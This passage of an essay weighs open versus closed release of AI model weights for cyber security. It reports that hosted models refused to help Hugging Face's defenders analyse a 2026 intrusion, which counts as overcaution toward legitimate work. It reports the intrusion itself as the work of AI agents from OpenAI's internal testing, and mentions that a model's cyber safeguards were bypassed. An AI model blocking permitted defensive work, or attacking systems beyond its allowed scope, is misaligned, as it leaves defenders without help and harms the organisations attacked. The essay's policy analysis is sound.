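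But unskilled attackers have few other routes to such a model, so release helps them most. Commey compared release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. The results show why removable safeguards can still be worthwhile, since such safeguards deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

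No single government can impose a delay on every developer. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both closed models, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. In August, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Such a ban could bind American developers and hosts, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. US chip controls may slow the training of future models, as Commey notes, but they can't undo a release. China could restrict its own developers, but its existing rules for public AI services don't let it recall copies held abroad.

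### What defenders would lose

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of security staff using an open model because hosted ones refused to help. The attacker was a system of AI agents, later traced to OpenAI's internal testing, that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the response team first asked leading models behind commercial APIs to analyse the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code.

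The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AI agents using the model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out which login details the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

Delangue runs a business built on open models, but Hugging Face's conclusion was more modest than his. The company wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model ready to run themselves. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) is a practical guide to doing this for security teams. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused or compare the models on the same requests under controlled conditions, so the case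 shows that a refusal can obstruct defenders but not how often this happens.

Closed providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, strict logging and a later review, as Commey proposes. They could also supply a model that a trusted organisation runs on its own servers, without publishing the weights. Either option would have met Hugging Face's immediate need, but only if Hugging Face had arranged access beforehand. A small company under attack might not have done so, while anyone with suitable hardware could download GLM-5.2.

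Privacy is another strong reason to run a model locally. The attack data included working login details, and Hugging Face did not have to send them to an outside company. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to keep their records in-house. A contract or a private cloud service can reduce the risk of using a closed model, but the customer still has to trust the provider and may lose access if the provider withdraws the model. Running a model locally also hides a hacker's requests, and no policy can preserve that privacy for a hospital while removing it for everyone else who downloads the model.

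Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims and study safeguards in ways that an API does not allow. Proud and Fram could edit a model's layers only because Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3, and the US government tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek without needing the company's cooperation. A developer could give approved researchers access to a closed model, but it would choose who studies its product. Researchers can do much of this work on small models, so this benefit is a weaker argument for publishing the most powerful ones.

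Open models can also be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, at the prices advertised then, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A small security team could use those savings to check far more of its own systems. Attackers pay the same low prices, so the benefit to society depends on whether defenders fix what they find.

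### Protection that works against any model

Defenders can make many attacks fail without knowing which model the attacker uses. Software owners can install fixes sooner, require logins and keep internal tools off the public internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run outside code, giving each account only the access it needs and using login credentials that expire quickly. An agent that steals one of these credentials can do less with it and has less time to use it.

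Organisations can also look for agents on their networks. SANS Internet Storm Center advises watching for automated accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Hugging Face detected its intruder with software that used AI to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Afterwards, it changed its systems so that a serious alert would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Such monitoring can produce false alarms, because companies increasingly run agents of their own.

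AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them, so defenders also need help deciding what to repair first. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks and ranks flaws found with AI and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, it has begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

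Repairs take time because someone has to test each one and install it without breaking a working system. A large bank can pay for this, but a small hospital or water company may have old equipment and only a few technical staff. Public money for repairs at those organisations would protect them whether hackers use DeepSeek, Claude or no AI at all.
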